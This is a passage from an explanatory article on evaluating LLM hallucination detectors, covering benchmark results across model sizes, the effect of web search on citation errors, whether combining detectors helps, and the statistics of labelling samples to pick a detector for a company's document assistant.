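The token counts are more useful than the times, which depend on hardware and software. The sampling-based detectors took over four seconds per example to generate 224 tokens, which suggests that they generated the samples one after another. Generating the five samples in parallel would cut the delay, but users would still pay for the same amount of text. Self-evaluation should also need less computation than it appears to here, since it needs the probability of only one token. The paper lists SAR at 5.1 seconds,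 but this apparently excludes the time to generate the five samples that SAR needs.

### Do the results apply to current models?

Most comparisons use open-weight target models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Results from the smaller ones may not hold even for the larger ones. These are the AUROCs that Li and colleagues report on TriviaQA for their smallest and largest target models:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.3-70B |
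|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Perplexity | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT-BERTScore | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| SAPLMA | 82.7 | 87.1 |
| LN-Entropy | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Self-evaluation | 76.2 | 85.8 |
| Self-reported confidence | 74.3 | 80.4 |

Self-evaluation, which asks the model about its own answer, is the worst option with the small model. With the large one, it beats every detector in the table except SAPLMA, and the sampling-based detectors are at the bottom. The larger model may be better at judging its own answers, and it may consistently repeat more of its remaining errors. The change is less clear on HaluEval's questions, where self-evaluation gained only 1 point and self-reported confidence lost 3. The trend may not continue in much larger models, but a ranking from a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about them.

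Li and colleagues say that closed models, very long contexts and fully interactive agents may behave differently, and that their benchmark does not certify detectors for high-stakes use.

Some comparisons of LLM judges include more recent models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Language models had inserted errors into half of the texts. A judge got full credit for a right verdict and half credit for "uncertain", so guessing or always answering "uncertain" would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% on factual texts in English and Chinese, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. Extended reasoning, web search and fine-tuning each helped somewhat, but the gains from fine-tuning didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of data.

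The judges did worse on records of agents at work, where the best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. The inserted errors were invented premises in a plan, wrong tool calls, and misreadings of tool output. Qiu and colleagues aimed for subtle errors that ordinary format checks would miss, so the judges may do better on the errors that agents usually make. All the detectors in the study are prompted language models, so it can't show whether another family of detectors would do better.

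### What changes when a model can search the web

*HalluHard* (2026) measures how often models hallucinate and shows how web search changes the errors that a detector has to find. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by two more turns. Outside coding, models must cite sources for their claims, and an LLM judge checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. Search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But some rates rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on coding.

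The type of error changed as well. These are the percentages of claims on research questions with each problem:

| Model | Source doesn't exist or is wrong | Source doesn't support the claim | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| The same with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| The same with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

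A detector that perfectly checked only the reference itself would catch 46% of the hallucinated claims Opus 4.5 makes without search (38.6 of 84.0), but only 24% of those it makes with search. For GPT-5.2, the detector's recall would fall from 37% to 12%. Any threshold or recall figure measured on a model without search therefore no longer applies once search is turned on.

The remaining errors are also harder to label. The judge in *HalluHard* agreed with people on 97.0% of verdicts about whether references were correct but on 87.9% of verdicts about whether the source supported the claim. Part of the difficulty is that many research papers are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they cited work they hadn't read in full.

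### Is it worth combining detectors?

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. Take two detectors that each flag 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of correct ones, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. With a base rate of 5%:

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Flag if either does | 96% | 19% | 21% |
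| Flag only if both do | 64% | 1% | 77% |

The last rule can also save money. If the cheaper detector runs first, the more expensive one needs to check only the 13.5% of answers that the first one flags. But if both detectors always make the same mistakes, combining them doesn't improve the results, and every row is the same as the first.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three groups of LLM judges on real conversations. The groups gave steadier results than single judges, but none beat the best single judge on any metric, which the study attributes to errors that the models share. The steadier results still have some value because a user doesn't know in advance which judge will be best.

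The strongest evidence for combining uncertainty measures comes from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026). It trained logistic regression and random forests on the scores of several measures, for models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combinations beat the best single measure in many settings, including on code for all four models. Where one measure was strong, logistic regression did at least as well as the more flexible random forest. The best combination had the lowest calibration error in 29 of 32 settings. In most settings, logistic regression's accuracy levelled off after only 200 to 300 labelled answers.

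Hussain and Kantarcioglu came to the opposite conclusion. Combining four of their methods lowered AUROC by 0.031 on TruthfulQA and 0.062 on RAGTruth, and raised it by 0.041 on HaluBench. They argue that combining weak detectors mostly amplifies noise. That may be right, but the loss on RAGTruth is about one standard error of a single AUROC on their test set of roughly 100 responses. They also describe the combination as trained without true labels, although one of the four methods, DRIFT, is trained on them.

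A combination can also be hard to use with a single threshold. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) trained and tested detectors on five different splits of each dataset. On questions with long texts, a method called Gated Hybrid had the highest average AUROC across the five splits, 0.731. When the study pooled the scores from all the splits before calculating AUROC, Gated Hybrid fell to 0.688, behind another method at 0.728. One likely reason is that each training run produced scores on a slightly different scale. A service may therefore have to reset its threshold each time it retrains its combination.

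### Choosing a detector for a company's own documents

Suppose a company uses a closed model to answer employees' questions from its policy documents. The company can't see the model's activations or token probabilities, and answers must appear within a few seconds. About 5% of the answers contain something the documents don't support.

The company first has to decide what counts as an error. Unsupported claims clearly do, but it may also want to catch correct answers that cite the wrong passage, which are common with long documents. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes a test with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but only 59 when the citation also had to be right. A detector that checks the answer against all the retrieved text would pass most of these cases, so the company would need to check each claim against the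 passage it cites. Checking answers against the documents will not reveal that a policy document is itself out of date.

The lack of access rules out perplexity and probes on the target model. SelfCheckGPT could still be used, but it needs several extra answers to each question and would miss a clause that the model misreads every time. Its NLI version also scored only 61 to 71 on RAGTruth in Li and colleagues' tests. That leaves a shortlist of grounding checkers and LLM judges that read the documents. A judge with a plain prompt is a good baseline, because Chen and colleagues found it competitive with more elaborate detectors on answers from retrieved documents. Answer length is a useful second baseline because it is trivial to compute.

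If 5% of answers are hallucinated, the company would have to label about 2,000 random answers to get a local sample with 100 hallucinated ones. In *HalluHard*, two annotators took around 10 hours to check about 120 claims from research papers, or 5 minutes per claim. At that speed, 2,000 answers with one claim each would take one person about 167 hours. Policy documents are probably quicker to check, but labelling them would still be a lot of work.

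Labeling mostly the answers that the baseline judge flags reduces the work, but it can give a poor estimate of the judge's recall. Suppose the judge flags 80 of the 100 hallucinated answers and 190 of the 1,900 correct ones. If the company labels all 270 flagged answers and a random tenth of the other 1,730, it needs 443 labels instead of 2,000. However, the random tenth will contain only about two of the 20 hallucinations that the judge missed. There is a 12% chance that it contains none, and the judge would then appear to have perfect recall. These labels are enough to estimate the judge's precision, but the company needs to label many more of the unflagged answers to estimate recall.

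Even a test on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers can reliably show only large differences between detectors. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is about 0.03, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.86. A company that tested two such detectors on separate samples would need a gap of about 0.09 to be confident that one was better. Testing both on the same answers helps, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. If the correlation between the two AUROCs is 0.8, a gap of about 0.04 is enough.

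The same applies at a fixed threshold. Suppose the grounding checker catches 80 of the 100 hallucinated answers and the judge catches 72, with 66 caught by both. The comparison then depends on the 20 answers that only one detector catches, 14 for the checker and 6 for the judge. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. If their false-alarm rates are also equal, the company could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

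The company should set the threshold on one part of the sample and measure recall and false alarms on the rest. Because the sample has to be split, two hundred labels are too few to train a combination of detectors, choose a threshold and test the result. The company also has to correct precision for the real base rate of hallucinations. In a sample with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, a detector with 80% recall and 10% false alarms has a precision of 89%. If only 5% of answers are hallucinated in use, its precision will be about 30%.

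A change of model, prompt or search system can alter both the base rate and the kinds of errors, so the company would need to label a new sample after each change. It can still use the old answers to check that the detector itself hasn't changed, but not to measure how well the detector handles the new system's errors.
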